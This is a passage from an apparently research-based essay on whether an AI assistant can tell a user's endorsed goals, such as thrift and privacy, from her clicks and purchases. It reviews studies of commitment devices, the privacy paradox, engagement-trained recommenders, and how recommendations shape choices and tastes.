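The people who abandoned their accounts seem to have believed that a small penalty would be enough to hold them, which is the explanation John favours. Those who best understood their own weakness for spending were less likely to sign up, but the ones who did chose larger penalties and defaulted less. If this explanation is right, the defaulters were wrong about their future behaviour, which isn't the same as being insincere about their goal.

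Take-up elsewhere looks similar. J-PAL's *Commitments to Save* (2021) reviews 12 randomised evaluations of 21 savings products with some form of commitment, and in every case more than 20% of people opened an account. They often wanted less restraint than the designers offered. Malawian farmers who could use both an ordinary account and a locked one made about 91% of their deposits in the ordinary one. In Kenya, researchers gave people a metal box for health savings and let them keep the key. Although they could open the box whenever they liked, they were 14 percentage points more likely to reach their savings goal than people without one, 34% of whom reached theirs. A labelled box seems unlikely to help people who don't care about the goal written on it.

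### Saving out of the next pay rise

Richard Thaler and Shlomo Benartzi designed a plan, described in *Save more tomorrow* (2004), in which employees agree in advance to put part of each future pay rise into their pension. Their contributions go up, but their take-home pay never goes down, and they can leave whenever they like. At the first company to try it, an adviser offered the plan to employees who had been unwilling to raise their contributions straight away. Of these, 78% joined, and 80% of those who joined were still in the plan at the fourth pay rise. Their average saving rate rose from 3.5% of pay to 13.6% over 40 months.

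Like Nora, these employees turned down thrift in the present but accepted it for later. An assistant that recorded only their first answer would have concluded that they didn't want to save. Still, Thaler and Benartzi didn't assign people to the plan at random, so those who joined may have been more willing to save than those who refused. Staying in a plan also takes little conviction when leaving it means filling in a form.

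Later results for automatic increases are much weaker, though they come from a different arrangement. Many American employers now raise contributions unless the employee opts out, so being in the scheme no longer shows that an employee wanted to be in it. In *Smaller than We Thought?*, Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024) studied 21 pension plans of this kind and found that, on average, 43% of employees accepted the first scheduled increase, 36% the second and 29% the third. In a separate comparison of staff hired just before and just after their employers changed the rules, the increases added only 0.2% of income to long-run saving.

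The reasons for that small figure support both sides. When people left a job, they cashed out 42% of the money in their accounts, as a sceptic would expect of reluctant savers. But the policy also added so little partly because most of the increases happened without it. Employees who had not been enrolled automatically also raised their contributions faster than those who had, and closed much of the gap by choice. Their first year alone would have made them look much less interested in saving than they turned out to be.

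### When people will sign anything

All of this assumes that people who accept a commitment want what it commits them to. Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2019) tested that assumption in *Who Chooses Commitment?* with 1,248 members of an American gym. They offered members a choice between $80 with no conditions and $80 only if they met a target number of gym visits over the next four weeks. The conditional offer can never pay more than the unconditional one, so choosing it looks like a clear sign of wanting to exercise more. When the target was 12 visits, 49% chose the conditional offer.

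Then the researchers offered the opposite contract, which paid the $80 only if the member went fewer than 12 times. Between 27% and 34% of members accepted a contract of this type, depending on the target. About half the people who committed to going more often also committed to going less often, and no plan for self-improvement explains both choices. Carrera and colleagues think many people misjudged what the contracts were worth, or tended to accept anything new they were offered. When the researchers truthfully told members that people at the gym tended to overestimate their future visits, fewer members took the contracts to go more often.

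This is a problem for the savings evidence, since the Philippine bank never offered an account that punished people for saving. But it doesn't show that the goal was insincere, because Carrera and colleagues also measured the wish to exercise in a better way. They asked members how often they expected to go and how much they would pay for a reward on each visit. Someone who expects to go eight times should value an extra dollar per visit at about $8. If she values it at more than that, the excess is how much she values the push to go. On average, members valued the change in their own behaviour at $1.78 per extra visit.

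So the average member did want to go more often, and the amount was modest. A figure like this also answers the sceptic's point about rates of exchange, because it measures how much people care about a goal as well as whether they do. Knowing that Nora is sincere about thrift wouldn't be enough to decide whether the assistant should weight it at 0.5 or 0.25.

### The privacy paradox

Privacy is a harder test than thrift, because it is difficult to see what a person gives up by disclosing something. People regularly say in surveys that they worry about their data, and the same people hand it over for small conveniences. Researchers call this the privacy paradox.

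Susan Athey, Christian Catalini and Catherine Tucker (2017), in *The Digital Privacy Paradox*, studied the gap between what people say about privacy and what they do, among more than 3,000 MIT undergraduates who had signed up for $100 in bitcoin. The researchers asked the students for their friends' email addresses and offered some students a pizza in exchange. Students offered the pizza were much less likely to protect their friends by giving false addresses, whatever they had said about privacy. This is close to a pure case of people setting aside a stated goal for a trivial reward, although the students mainly gave up their friends' privacy rather than their own.

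The same experiment undermines revealed preferences about as much as stated ones. The students also had to choose a digital wallet, and the order of the wallets on the screen affected how private a wallet they picked. Reassuring but irrelevant information about encryption made them less likely to take steps against surveillance. If the order of a list can change how much privacy a student chooses, her choice is a poor measure of how much she values privacy.

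The legal scholar Daniel Solove goes further in *The Myth of the Privacy Paradox* (2021), arguing that there is no paradox. A person who discloses something is judging the risk in one setting, with one company and one kind of data, whereas her attitude to privacy concerns its value in general. Giving a shop her address to receive a parcel doesn't imply that she'd let it sell a list of her medicines. Solove adds that nobody could manage privacy company by company, because there are too many companies and nobody can foresee how they will later use the data. Someone who cares a great deal about privacy may sensibly decide that reading one more policy isn't worth ten minutes, and others disclose because they no longer expect any control.

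Solove is right that one disclosure proves little. But taken too far, his argument would mean that no evidence could count against a person's claim to value privacy, which was the sceptic's original complaint. If someone disclosed everything in every setting, even where refusing was easy and made a difference, we would have good reason to doubt her claim.

In April 2021 Apple made it easy for iPhone users to refuse tracking. Until then, apps could use the phone's advertising identifier to follow its owner across other companies' apps and websites unless the owner found a setting and turned this off, which most had not done. Apple then required each app to ask first, and barred apps from withholding features from people who refused. Estimates of how many agreed range from under a fifth to nearly half, partly because the analytics firms that made them counted different users and apps. Even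 by the highest estimates, many people who had apparently accepted tracking for years refused it once refusing took one tap.

The years of apparent acceptance were therefore weak evidence of indifference. The refusals show only that people prefer privacy when it is free, not that anyone would pay £1 a month for it. Apple's question wasn't neutral either, since it used the word "track", which few people like. Nora hasn't yet been offered a similar choice. The closest equivalent would be a travel app that filled in her forms without reading her contacts. If she ignored it and kept the one that reads everything, it would seem that she didn't mean her instruction about privacy.

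AI agents now ask for permission as well. Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of Claude Code, its programming agent, approve 93% of the agent's requests to run commands or change files. Most of these requests are for steps in a task the user has just assigned, so approval is usually the right answer, and Anthropic itself warns that people stop reading prompts when they see too many. An assistant that learned from approvals alone would miss this and conclude that its users hardly care what it does. Anthropic's research on how people supervise the agent gives another reason not to read approval as indifference. New users let it run without asking in about 20% of sessions and experienced users in over 40%, yet the experienced users also interrupted it more often while it worked, having moved their attention from the prompts to the work. Programmers' approvals of file edits are also only a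 loose guide to how people treat requests for their personal data.

### Phones and news feeds

Time on social media offers a cleaner test than money or data, because a phone records every minute and people can limit themselves for free. Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song (2022), in *Digital Addiction*, studied about 2,000 American smartphone users. They gave some participants a tool for setting daily limits on their own apps. If a participant loosened a limit, the change took effect the next day. These participants cut their use of social media, web browsers and YouTube by 22 minutes a day, or about 16%, over 12 weeks, even though nobody paid them to use less.

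A second group earned $2.50 for every hour they cut from their phone use. They cut it by 56 minutes a day during the three weeks of payment, and were still using their phones 19 minutes a day less in the three weeks after the payments stopped. So part of what looked like a preference for scrolling was habit. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song fitted an economic model to these results and estimated that self-control problems account for 31% of social media use.

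That estimate depends on the model, but it suggests that each side is partly right. If it holds, a user would rather not have spent nearly a third of the minutes in her record, and a system that counts those minutes as wants is making a large mistake. A designer who treated all scrolling as weakness would be making a larger mistake, because the user is content with the other two thirds or so.

All these experiments rely on people wanting to restrain themselves. Another approach is to ask people about their values in a way that gives them less reason to show off. Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, did this with 20 Americans aged 19 to 24. Each participant had one minute to scroll through a mock feed of eight real Facebook posts and react as usual. They then divided ten coins among eight similar posts to show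 how much of each kind they wanted in an ideal feed. They gave significantly more coins to reliable sources, but they had not reacted to those sources any more than to unreliable ones.

Allocating coins commits people to no more than words do, so the researchers added a second task. Each participant chose one of three fictional people, such as an 18-year-old with no fixed politics, and arranged a feed for that person from 15 posts while explaining the decisions aloud. The researchers reasoned that people have less need to flatter themselves when the feed isn't theirs. Most participants put trustworthy sources at the top and discarded posts that seemed biased or conspiratorial. The participants' feeds resembled a ranking by likes and shares less than randomly ordered feeds did.

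Four of the 20 produced something close to the popularity ranking. Two did it on purpose, because they had decided to think like a social media company. The other two wanted an educational and trustworthy feed but didn't know which outlets were reliable. An observer who saw only the finished feeds couldn't have told that the second pair valued accuracy.

Designing a feed for someone else reduces one bias and may add another. People often want others to eat better than they do themselves, and a participant who fills a fictional teenager's feed with fact-checks may not want that feed for themselves. A researcher was also watching on a video call. Kim and colleagues excluded the four people who showed no gap between their stated values and their behavior, but the gap was easy to show. A participant only had to react to a low-quality post after giving that kind of post one coin or none, when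 an even split would have given each post just 1.25. The study is better evidence that young people can turn their stated values into consistent decisions than that they would choose to live by those decisions every day.

### Telling an endorsed goal from lip service

To test whether Nora means what she typed, an assistant could start by offering her a commitment. On a Sunday afternoon, it might offer to hide paid delivery on weekdays unless she unlocks it the day before. The gym experiment shows that it should also offer the opposite commitment at another time, such as a rule that always books the fastest slot, and give her answer less weight if she accepts both.

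Accepting is more informative than declining. As an invented example, suppose half of all users who ask for thrift mean it, and 40% of those accept the Sunday rule, compared with 20% of the others. Among 100 users, 20 sincere users and 10 insincere ones accept, so an acceptance raises the chance that a user is sincere from 50% to 67%. Of the 70 who decline, 30 are sincere, so a refusal lowers the chance only to 43%. Nora might decline the rule because she wants to stay flexible, or because she knows she would unlock it every evening.

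Asking about regret takes less effort, but the answers are easier to misread. By the next morning she has eaten the fast dinner and only the £6 charge is left, so almost any purchase looks worse. The assistant should therefore also ask about the evenings when she waited for free delivery. If she regrets paying for fast delivery but is glad about the evenings she waited, her choices conflict with her goal. If she regrets both equally, she probably just dislikes whatever she had to give up.

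A goal that Nora affirms in March and again in September, in answer to differently worded questions, is more likely to be hers than one she ticked once on a set-up screen. Stability alone isn't enough, since a person can repeat a respectable opinion for decades without meaning to act on it. Stability is stronger evidence when she has had a chance to drop the goal and has kept it, as the Philippine savers did when their accounts unlocked. If her answer changes, the first one may still have been true when she gave it, since she may have had a pay rise in between.

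The most useful test is probably to make the goal easier to act on and see whether she does. The J-PAL review describes a telecommunications company in Afghanistan that opened savings accounts for two groups of employees and topped up whatever they paid in by a quarter. The company set the starting contribution at 5% of salary for one group and zero for the other, and both groups could change the rate. Two months later, 68% of the first group were contributing, compared with 28% of the second. The second group's behaviour would have been a bad guide to how many employees were willing to save, though some of the first group may not have bothered to opt out.

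The assistant could shorten Nora's wait for free delivery in steps, from an hour to half an hour to ten minutes, and let her choose at lunchtime as well as at seven in the evening. Removing the wait altogether would prove too little, because almost everyone prefers the cheaper of two identical deliveries. If she switches to free delivery at half an hour, she means what she said about thrift, and the assistant has also learned roughly how long she will wait to save £6. If she still pays £6 to avoid a ten-minute wait, even when she chooses at lunchtime, and doesn't regret it the next day, the sceptic is right about her deliveries and the assistant should give thrift less weight when it arranges them.

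## Do engagement-trained recommenders depart from what users say they want?

In a 2023 survey, Twitter users slightly preferred the tweets the ranking algorithm selected to a list of recent ones, but they liked its political tweets less. Much of the evidence on recommenders is similarly mixed. Systems that learn from engagement, such as clicks, replies and watch time, match what people say they want fairly well in some areas and badly in others.

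Platforms profit by selling their users' attention, but a platform run only to please its users could make many of the same mistakes.

### Chips and salad

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) open *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* with a party host deciding whether to refill a bowl of potato chips after a guest has eaten nearly all of it. The guest may love chips, or may be hoping that the host will move the bowl somewhere else. If the bowl had held salad, the host could safely have refilled it. A host who looks only at how fast the bowls empty can't tell these cases apart.

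Their mathematical model splits a platform's user into two decision-makers. System 1 is impulsive and reacts only to the item on the screen. System 2 thinks ahead, and the model treats its preferences as what the user really wants. The user sees one post or video after another. If an item appeals to system 1, the user moves on to the next without considering whether to leave. If it doesn't, system 2 decides whether to stay.

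Four quantities determine how a visit goes:

- v is the average value of an item to system 2 while system 2 is still interested.
- W is the value of whatever else the user could be doing in that time.
- q is the chance, after each item, that system 2 still wants more. A high q means that the user takes a long time to have had enough.
- p is the chance that an item hooks system 1. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness".

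At first, system 2 is enjoying itself. This lasts for 1 ÷ (1 − q) items on average, and each one leaves the user better off by v − W. Then system 2 has had enough, but the user can't leave until an item fails to hook system 1. That takes another p ÷ (1 − p) items on average, and each one costs the user W. Adding the two parts together gives:

session length = 1 ÷ (1 − q) + p ÷ (1 − p)

welfare = (v − W) ÷ (1 − q) − pW ÷ (1 − p)

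Raising p therefore makes the session longer and the user worse off. The table uses invented numbers, with v = 2 and W = 1.

| Content | q | p | Session length | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.8 | 0 | 5 items | 5 |
| Holds system 2's interest for longer | 0.9 | 0 | 10 items | 10 |
| More moreish | 0.8 | 3/4 | 8 items | 2 |
| More moreish still | 0.8 | 5/6 | 10 items | 0 |

A platform that sees only session length would rate the second and fourth rows equally, because both double the time people stay. But one doubles users' welfare and the other reduces it to zero. If the content were any more moreish than in the last row, the user would be better off staying away and would stop visiting, which Kleinberg and colleagues compare to going "cold turkey". They prove that if the platform can change only moreishness, the content that produces the longest sessions always leaves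 the user with zero welfare.

Moreish content isn't always bad for people. If the more moreish videos are also more enjoyable, welfare can rise for a while before it falls. Engagement can also be a poor measure of welfare when nobody is hooked, because some content keeps people interested for longer but gives them less per item, such as a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have been enough.

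Choosing content for engagement lowers the user's welfare only slightly if no content is very moreish and all of it has roughly equal value. Suppose that p is never above α and that the average value of the content is always within β of v₀. Then choosing for engagement lowers the user's welfare by at most 2βT + α(v₀ + β) ÷ (1 − α), where T is the session length under the content that would be best for the user. With α and β both at 0.05, v₀ at 2 and T at 5, the loss is at most about 0.6, out of a possible welfare of about 5.

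A shopping assistant would struggle to meet the requirement of equal value, since its suggestions range from saving a few pence on salt to hundreds of pounds on a holiday. The model also assumes that users can predict how good a visit will be for them overall, which is why they eventually leave a platform that makes them worse off. This is less plausible for privacy, because if Nora never learns what a travel app does with her contacts, she has no reason to stop using the app.

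### What Twitter users wanted to see

In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) looked for this kind of gap on Twitter. In February 2023, they recruited 806 American users and collected the first ten tweets that the platform's algorithm would have shown each of them, along with the ten most recent tweets from the accounts each person followed. Participants saw all of these tweets in random order and answered questions about each one, including what emotions its author expressed, how it made them feel and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

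The study measures differences in standard deviations, a unit based on how much the answers varied in the chronological feed. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one. The algorithm's tweets expressed more anger, by 0.47 overall and 0.75 among political tweets. They were also more hostile to the other political side, by 0.24, and left readers feeling worse about that side, by 0.17. Readers felt angrier after the algorithm's tweets, but also slightly happier.

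When asked what they wanted to see, users rated the algorithm's tweets 0.06 higher overall than the chronological ones, but they rated its political tweets 0.18 lower. Twitter had found in its own experiments that the algorithm makes people spend more time on the platform. Extra time was therefore a reasonable guide to what these users said they wanted in general, but a poor guide to what they said they wanted from political tweets.

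Milli and colleagues then built a third feed for each person from the ten tweets, out of about 20, that the person most wanted to see. It was less angry, less partisan and less hostile than the algorithm's feed. But almost all of the improvement came from removing tweets by the other side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in the algorithm's feed, so giving people what they asked for may have made the feed more one-sided.

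The researchers had only about 20 tweets per person to choose from, and the engagement algorithm had picked half of them. A larger pool might have included civil tweets from the other side that people would have welcomed. In another version, the researchers broke ties between equally wanted tweets by preferring the less hostile ones. This greatly reduced hostility without giving readers more tweets from their own side.

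Even a perfect record of which tweets a person wants would leave out some of what they endorse. Someone might turn down each tweet from the other side and still think, on reflection, that they ought to know what the other side is saying. Similarly, if Nora's assistant asked her about each purchase separately, she might sincerely approve them all and still want the monthly total to be lower.

In a later study, *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) asked 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter) about 19 basic values, such as caring, tradition and concern for nature. They used a language model to label the values expressed in posts. Users' values had a correlation of 0.30 with the values in posts from accounts they followed, and of −0.15 with the values in posts the algorithm promoted. The algorithm tended to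 promote posts that suited users less well than posts from the accounts they had chosen.

Replies may partly explain the mismatch. The posts people liked and reposted fitted their values fairly well, but those they replied to fitted less well, and for Democrats the correlation was slightly negative. People sometimes reply to argue. Replies were only 6.8% of the recorded engagement, but X has given a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. Epstein and colleagues suggest that this could create a feedback loop in which people argue with posts they dislike and the algorithm shows them more of those posts. They haven't tested that explanation directly, and their data on individual engagement came from only 149 people. In a repeat of the study, the mismatch appeared again for Democrats, but the correlation for Republicans was slightly positive.

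### How quick choices become a biased ranking

If system 1 causes part of the gap, algorithms that learn from hurried choices should depart further from what people want than those that learn from careful ones. Agan, Davenport and colleagues tested this in *Automating Automaticity* (2023), using people's tendency to favour members of their own group.

In their first experiment, 981 people picked four films from a list. The researchers randomly assigned each film a recommendation from a stranger whose name suggested a race and gender. Some participants had 15 minutes and were told this was plenty. Others had five minutes and a clock counting down in milliseconds. The unhurried group was 1.4 percentage points more likely to choose a film if the recommender's name suggested someone like themselves, and the hurried group was 3.1 points more likely.

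The researchers then trained one ranking algorithm on the hurried choices and another on the unhurried choices. The first placed films recommended by the user's own group 2.7 places higher than the others, and the second placed them about one place higher. Ranking can exaggerate a preference, as in Steck's thought experiment about the viewer who is recommended only romances.

A second experiment, with 753 white men, supports the theory less clearly. Neither their hurried nor their unhurried choices showed a statistically significant bias towards their own group. The algorithms still favoured that group, by 3.3 places when trained on hurried choices and 1.9 when trained on unhurried ones.

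Agan and colleagues next compared two algorithms on Facebook. News Feed orders friends' posts and learns from what people do as they scroll. People You May Know suggests new friends, and users reported thinking more carefully about those choices. Among 662 American users, News Feed placed posts by friends of the user's own race 1.19 places higher than equally wanted posts by other friends. The researchers found no such bias in People You May Know. The results were similar among 200 users in India, where they compared Hindus and Muslims.

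For 104 of the American users, the researchers also recorded the last ten posts they had reacted to or commented on. People of the user's own race wrote 44.7% of the posts users said they most wanted, 50.5% of the first ten News Feed showed them, and 59.9% of those they responded to. The feed's share fell between what users said and what they did, as we would expect if the feed had learned from their behaviour. However, users could respond only to posts they had seen.

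The Facebook comparison is weaker evidence about haste than the first experiment, because the two algorithms differ in many other ways. The researchers also asked how much users wanted to see each post, but only how familiar each suggested friend was. Still, the results suggest how an assistant could go wrong without any bias in its design. Nora orders dinner in a hurry several times a week and plans a holiday perhaps twice a year, so most of her assistant's data would come from her least careful decisions. She probably responds even more quickly to apps that ask for her location.

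The Facebook and Twitter studies seem to conflict on whether following stated preferences makes a feed more mixed. In the Facebook study, the posts people said they wanted came from a more racially mixed group than the posts they responded to. In the Twitter study, a feed built on stated preferences contained less from the other political side. Milli and colleagues suggest that people may favour their own political side partly on purpose, in which case slowing them down would do little to change it.

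### When the best option is the wrong one to suggest

An assistant that knew exactly what Nora endorsed could still serve her badly if it suggested nothing else. In *Recommendation and Temptation*, Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2025) describe how one of them, a film fan, ordered a DVD of *Lawrence of Arabia*, returned it unwatched four months later, and finally watched the film on a 15-hour flight, when there was little else to do.

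In their model, every option has an enrichment score, which is how much it gives the user of what they genuinely want, and a temptation score, which is how appealing it is at the moment of choice. The user picks the option with the highest value of:

choice score = λ × enrichment + (1 − λ) × temptation

Here λ is the weight the user gives to enrichment when choosing. The user can also ignore the recommendations and do something else. This model is closer to Nora's situation than the one from Kleinberg and colleagues, because it describes which option someone picks rather than how long they stay on a platform. The table applies it to one of her evenings, with invented scores and λ at 0.25.

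| Option | Enrichment | Temptation | Choice score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free delivery tomorrow | 8 | 2 | 3.5 |
| £2 delivery later this evening | 6 | 7 | 6.75 |
| £6 delivery within the hour | 4 | 8 | 7 |
| A takeaway, ordered elsewhere | 2 | 8 | 6.5 |

If the assistant suggests only free delivery, Nora orders a takeaway and gets an enrichment of 2. If it suggests the £2 delivery, she accepts and gets 6. If it also suggests the £6 delivery, she chooses that and gets only 4. An assistant that ranked options by her past choices would put the £6 delivery first.

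Anwar and colleagues prove that, with full information, the best strategy is to recommend whichever option leads to the most enrichment on average, allowing for what the user will actually do. To estimate the scores, they combine people's choices with their ratings, assuming that people weigh enrichment more heavily when they rate something than when they choose it.

They tested the method on 1,000 simulated users, and it did better than recommending by clicks, ratings, enrichment alone or temptation alone. When the platform's content was more enriching than the alternatives, recommending by clicks did better than recommending by ratings, because it kept people away from those less enriching alternatives.

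The researchers also used MovieLens, a collection of 32 million film ratings. It doesn't record which films people came across but chose not to watch, so they simulated those choices from the dates of the ratings. They assumed that the ratings reflected enrichment alone, fitted their model to the data, and used it to simulate how users would respond to each type of recommender. Their method again performed best, but the simulated users behaved according to the same assumptions the method relies on. The test shows that the method can work when it starts from real ratings, but it doesn't show whether real people choose as the model describes.

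### The defence of engagement

Defenders of engagement-based ranking have some good evidence. In the Facebook study, News Feed tended to rank posts higher when users said they wanted to see them. On X, the posts people liked and reposted reflected their values. Twitter's users slightly preferred its algorithm's choices overall. A platform that ignored engagement would lose a lot of information about what people want.

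An American court accepted a stronger version of this defence in November 2025, when it ruled for Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, in a case about whether the company had an illegal monopoly. The government argued that Meta had made its apps worse by neglecting posts from friends and family. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal District Court Rejects the FTC’s Monopolization Case Against Meta Platforms*, the court found that Meta had moved towards videos from strangers in response to consumer preferences. The court also gave little weight to surveys in which users criticised Meta, because it thought the tone of media coverage had largely shaped their answers.

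The judge wrote that, "whatever users might say they desire", they came to the apps for videos picked just for them. The ruling relies partly on Meta's own experiments, but the published version blacks out most of the details. Pixel Envy's blog post *Meta Prevails in U.S. Antitrust Case* suggests that the experiments measured how much people used the apps, not how satisfied they were. If that is right, the experiments don't show whether people valued the videos or just found them hard to resist. The court's objection to surveys is reasonable for general questions about a famous company, but it applies less to the Twitter audit, which asked people about particular tweets they had just read.

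More basically, defenders of engagement need to explain why satisfying the preferences behind people's clicks makes them better off. Khosrowi and Beck (2026), in *Like It or Not*, argue that recommender researchers have no coherent answer. Researchers commonly say that a recommender estimates people's preferences to find items that are good for them. This assumes that getting what we prefer is what makes our lives go well, and that our choices reveal the preferences that matter. Khosrowi and Beck argue that researchers rarely defend these assumptions, and that the assumptions rely on economic theories that behavioural science and philosophy have since undermined.

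Their criticism also applies to some alternatives to engagement. Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the reflective system speaks for the whole person. Anwar and colleagues use enrichment to mean whatever the user genuinely wants, without saying what that is. A tired person who wants an easy evening isn't always making a mistake, and someone who reflects carefully may be repeating what they believe they ought to want.

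Other philosophers think that preferences are the right standard. In *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, Fumagalli defends the view that people are better off when they get what they would prefer if they were well informed. Among the objections he answers is one about "inner rational agents", the idea that beneath our mistakes is a consistent chooser whose preferences we could recover. Even if his defence succeeds, it supports satisfying informed preferences, and a click is at best indirect evidence of those. Nora could accept his view and still object to an assistant that learned her goals from what she ordered at seven in the evening.

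### What this means for thrift and privacy

None of these studies measured whether a recommender gave less weight to saving money or guarding privacy than its users wanted. *Welfare Properties of Profit Maximizing Recommender Systems*, by Zhang, Ferreira and colleagues, comes closest on saving money. It reports a field experiment in which a video-on-demand company randomly varied the prices of films and how prominently it recommended them. This let the researchers measure how sensitive viewers were to price at each level of prominence. But purchases alone can't show whether viewers later regretted spending the money.

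The studies of feeds show that a system trained on behaviour can give people less of what they say they want, and that the gap depends on which behaviour it learns from. The gap might be smaller for a shopping assistant, because Nora sees the £6 charge and may adjust her choices. It might equally be larger, because thrift usually means giving up something now for a later benefit. The comparison with feeds is even weaker for privacy, because Twitter users could judge a tweet as soon as they had read it, whereas Nora may never find out what happened to her data.

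Another limit is that the Twitter audit and the Facebook study each compared feeds with stated preferences at a single point in time, so neither could show whether the gap was growing. In the worked example of Nora's assistant, the weight on thrift halved in the first round whether or not the assistant corrected for how often it suggested thrift, but only the uncorrected weight kept falling. An audit after the first round would have found the same gap in both cases. To distinguish the two cases, researchers would have to ask the same users about their goals every few months and give the assistant the same test purchases each time to see whether price still counted for as much.

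## Do recommendations change what people want?

Recommendations change what people choose, and they can change what people expect to enjoy. There is much less evidence that they change the goals people endorse. Some opinions and values have shifted in short experiments, but nobody seems to have tracked users' endorsed goals over months of use.

Suppose Nora has used her assistant for a year and tells a friend that she now always pays for fast delivery. The assistant could have changed any of four things about her.

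| What changed | What it might look like | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| What she knows about | She doesn't realise that free delivery is still available. | She chooses differently once someone mentions it. |
| What she expects to enjoy | She assumes that waiting until tomorrow would be miserable. | Her forecast changes after she tries it. |
| What she habitually does | She taps the £6 option without looking at the others. | She keeps tapping it after the suggestions stop. |
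| What she endorses | She no longer thinks that saving money matters. | She says so on reflection, with all the options in view. |

Only a change in the last row would mean she had stopped valuing thrift. In the other three cases she would still want to save, and better information or a different default might be enough to help her.

### What people know about and expect to enjoy

MovieLens is a non-commercial website that predicts how much each user will like each film. Aridor, Kluver and colleagues (2022), in *The Economics of Recommender Systems*, used it to test whether recommendations do more than bring films to people's attention. For each of more than 1,000 users, they randomly divided the 750 films the site rated most suitable into three groups. The site could recommend films only from the first group. Surveys asked users how good they expected films in the second group to be, which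 drew attention to those films without praising them. The site neither recommended nor asked about films in the third group.

Over six months, users watched about 12 of every 1,000 films that were not mentioned to them, 14 of every 1,000 that appeared only in surveys, and 30 of every 1,000 that were eligible to be recommended. Awareness alone therefore explains little of the effect. When users had been unsure about a film, a recommendation made them surer of what to expect and moved their expectations closer to the site's prediction. They also became more likely to open the film's details page, by 4.5 percentage points from a base of 1.2%.

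None of this requires a change in taste. Someone who learns that a film is better than she thought wants to see it for the same reasons as before. But learning can narrow what people choose. Users also learned something about similar films when they watched one, and Aridor and colleagues point out that this could create a feedback loop on the user's side. People watch what the site recommends, become surer about similar films, and so are more likely to choose films like that again. After fifty fast deliveries, Nora would know what fast delivery is like and might have only a vague idea of the alternatives.

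A displayed prediction can also affect how people rate something they have already watched. *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?* (Adomavicius and colleagues, 2013) tested this in three laboratory experiments, the first two with television programmes. Participants' ratings moved towards the rating the system had shown them, an effect psychologists call anchoring. We can't tell from the ratings whether people's enjoyment of a programme changed or they just used the displayed number to decide what to write. Either way, a system that learns from such ratings is partly learning from its own predictions.

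A recommender's influence is also easy to overestimate, because a good one recommends what people would have chosen anyway. Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, fitted a model to the viewing data of two million Netflix users. They estimate that recommending a title to an average user triples the chance that the user watches it. This basic effect explains only 6.8% of the gap in viewing between the people Netflix targets with a title and average users who don't see it recommended. Just over half of the gap exists because the targeted people were already more likely to watch, and the rest because recommendations work better on them. The study measured only choices, so it doesn't show whether anyone's taste changed.

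### Undervaluing what you never try

People can be wrong about what they like, and their choices can prevent them from finding out. Della Lena, Muscillo and Pin (2026), in *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried it?*, model a consumer whose tastes are fixed but unknown to her. She has to infer them from experience, as a statistician would estimate the effect of each ingredient from a series of recipes. If two ingredients always appear together, she can learn how much she likes the pair but not how much each ingredient contributes.

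Suppose Nora values two things about her evening orders, speed and not having to plan. She thinks that speed is worth £7 to her and not planning is worth £2, but she has these the wrong way round. The £6 delivery provides both, so she expects £9 of benefit and gets £9. In the model, she learns only from surprises, and the average surprise from an order is:

surprise = sum over features of (amount of the feature × (true value − estimated value))

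For the £6 delivery, this is (2 − 7) + (7 − 2) = 0, so she can order it every evening for years without correcting either mistake.

Now suppose the assistant offers to schedule free delivery for her automatically. This spares her the planning but isn't fast. She expects it to be worth £2, compared with £9 − £6 = £3 for the fast option, so she declines. It would actually be worth £7. Trying it a few times would probably change her mind, but an assistant that learns from acceptances would tend to stop offering it after she refuses.

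Della Lena and colleagues prove that consumers learn fastest when they experience each good separately. A company that doesn't know which mistakes its customers are making can slow their learning most by repeatedly offering goods they have often had together. Unusual combinations speed up learning. An assistant that kept repeating Nora's usual order would tend to slow her learning, even if nobody planned it.

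The result is mathematical, and the model assumes that people draw the right conclusions from their experience, so we can't use it to estimate how often this happens. But it shows that apparent user drift may have another explanation. Nora might sincerely say that free delivery isn't worth the wait, even though her tastes haven't changed in a year and she has never tested the claim. The hot stove effect is similar, except that it starts with a bad experience, and Nora doesn't need one to be put off free delivery.

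### Habits and musical tastes

Music studies have followed people for longer than most other studies have, and they suggest a nudge can wear off quickly. In *Exploring the longitudinal effects of nudging on users' music genre exploration behavior*, Liang and Willemsen (2022) asked Spotify users to explore an unfamiliar genre of their choice over six weeks. Half first received a playlist of tracks typical of the genre, and half received one closer to their existing tastes. From the second session, participants could adjust a slider between the two kinds of playlist. Of the 338 people who completed two sessions, 251 completed all four.

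A week after the first playlist, people who had started with typical tracks set the slider about 0.08 further towards the genre, on a scale from 0 to 1. This difference faded in later sessions. Participants tried different positions and on average settled at around 0.6, slightly closer to their own tastes than to the genre, wherever they had begun.

After six weeks, the tracks people played most on Spotify outside the sessions had moved a little closer to the genre they were exploring, and the shift was larger for those who had started with typical tracks. So the first playlist may have had some lasting influence, even though it no longer affected the slider. But Liang and Willemsen had no group that explored without the tool, and they acknowledge that something else could have caused the change. Playing the study's own playlists could also have added tracks from that genre to people's most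 played. And participants had chosen a genre they were curious about, so any change was one they had sought.

Porcaro, Gómez and Castillo (2022), in *Assessing the Impact of Music Recommendation Diversity on Listeners*, studied attitudes as well as listening. They recruited 110 people in southern Europe who had little knowledge of electronic music or didn't much like it. After four weeks of ordinary listening, participants received a mix of electronic music each weekday for four weeks, then had four weeks without recommendations. One group's mixes were much more varied than the other's. The varied mixes made listeners more open to electronic music, and exposure weakened some of people's good and bad associations with it.

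This is better evidence of a change in taste than a list of played tracks, because the researchers questioned people before, during and after the recommendations. But both groups received recommendations, so the comparison shows the effect of variety, not what would have happened without recommendations. Participants also listened because the researchers paid them to, whereas Nora could easily ignore a suggestion for free delivery.

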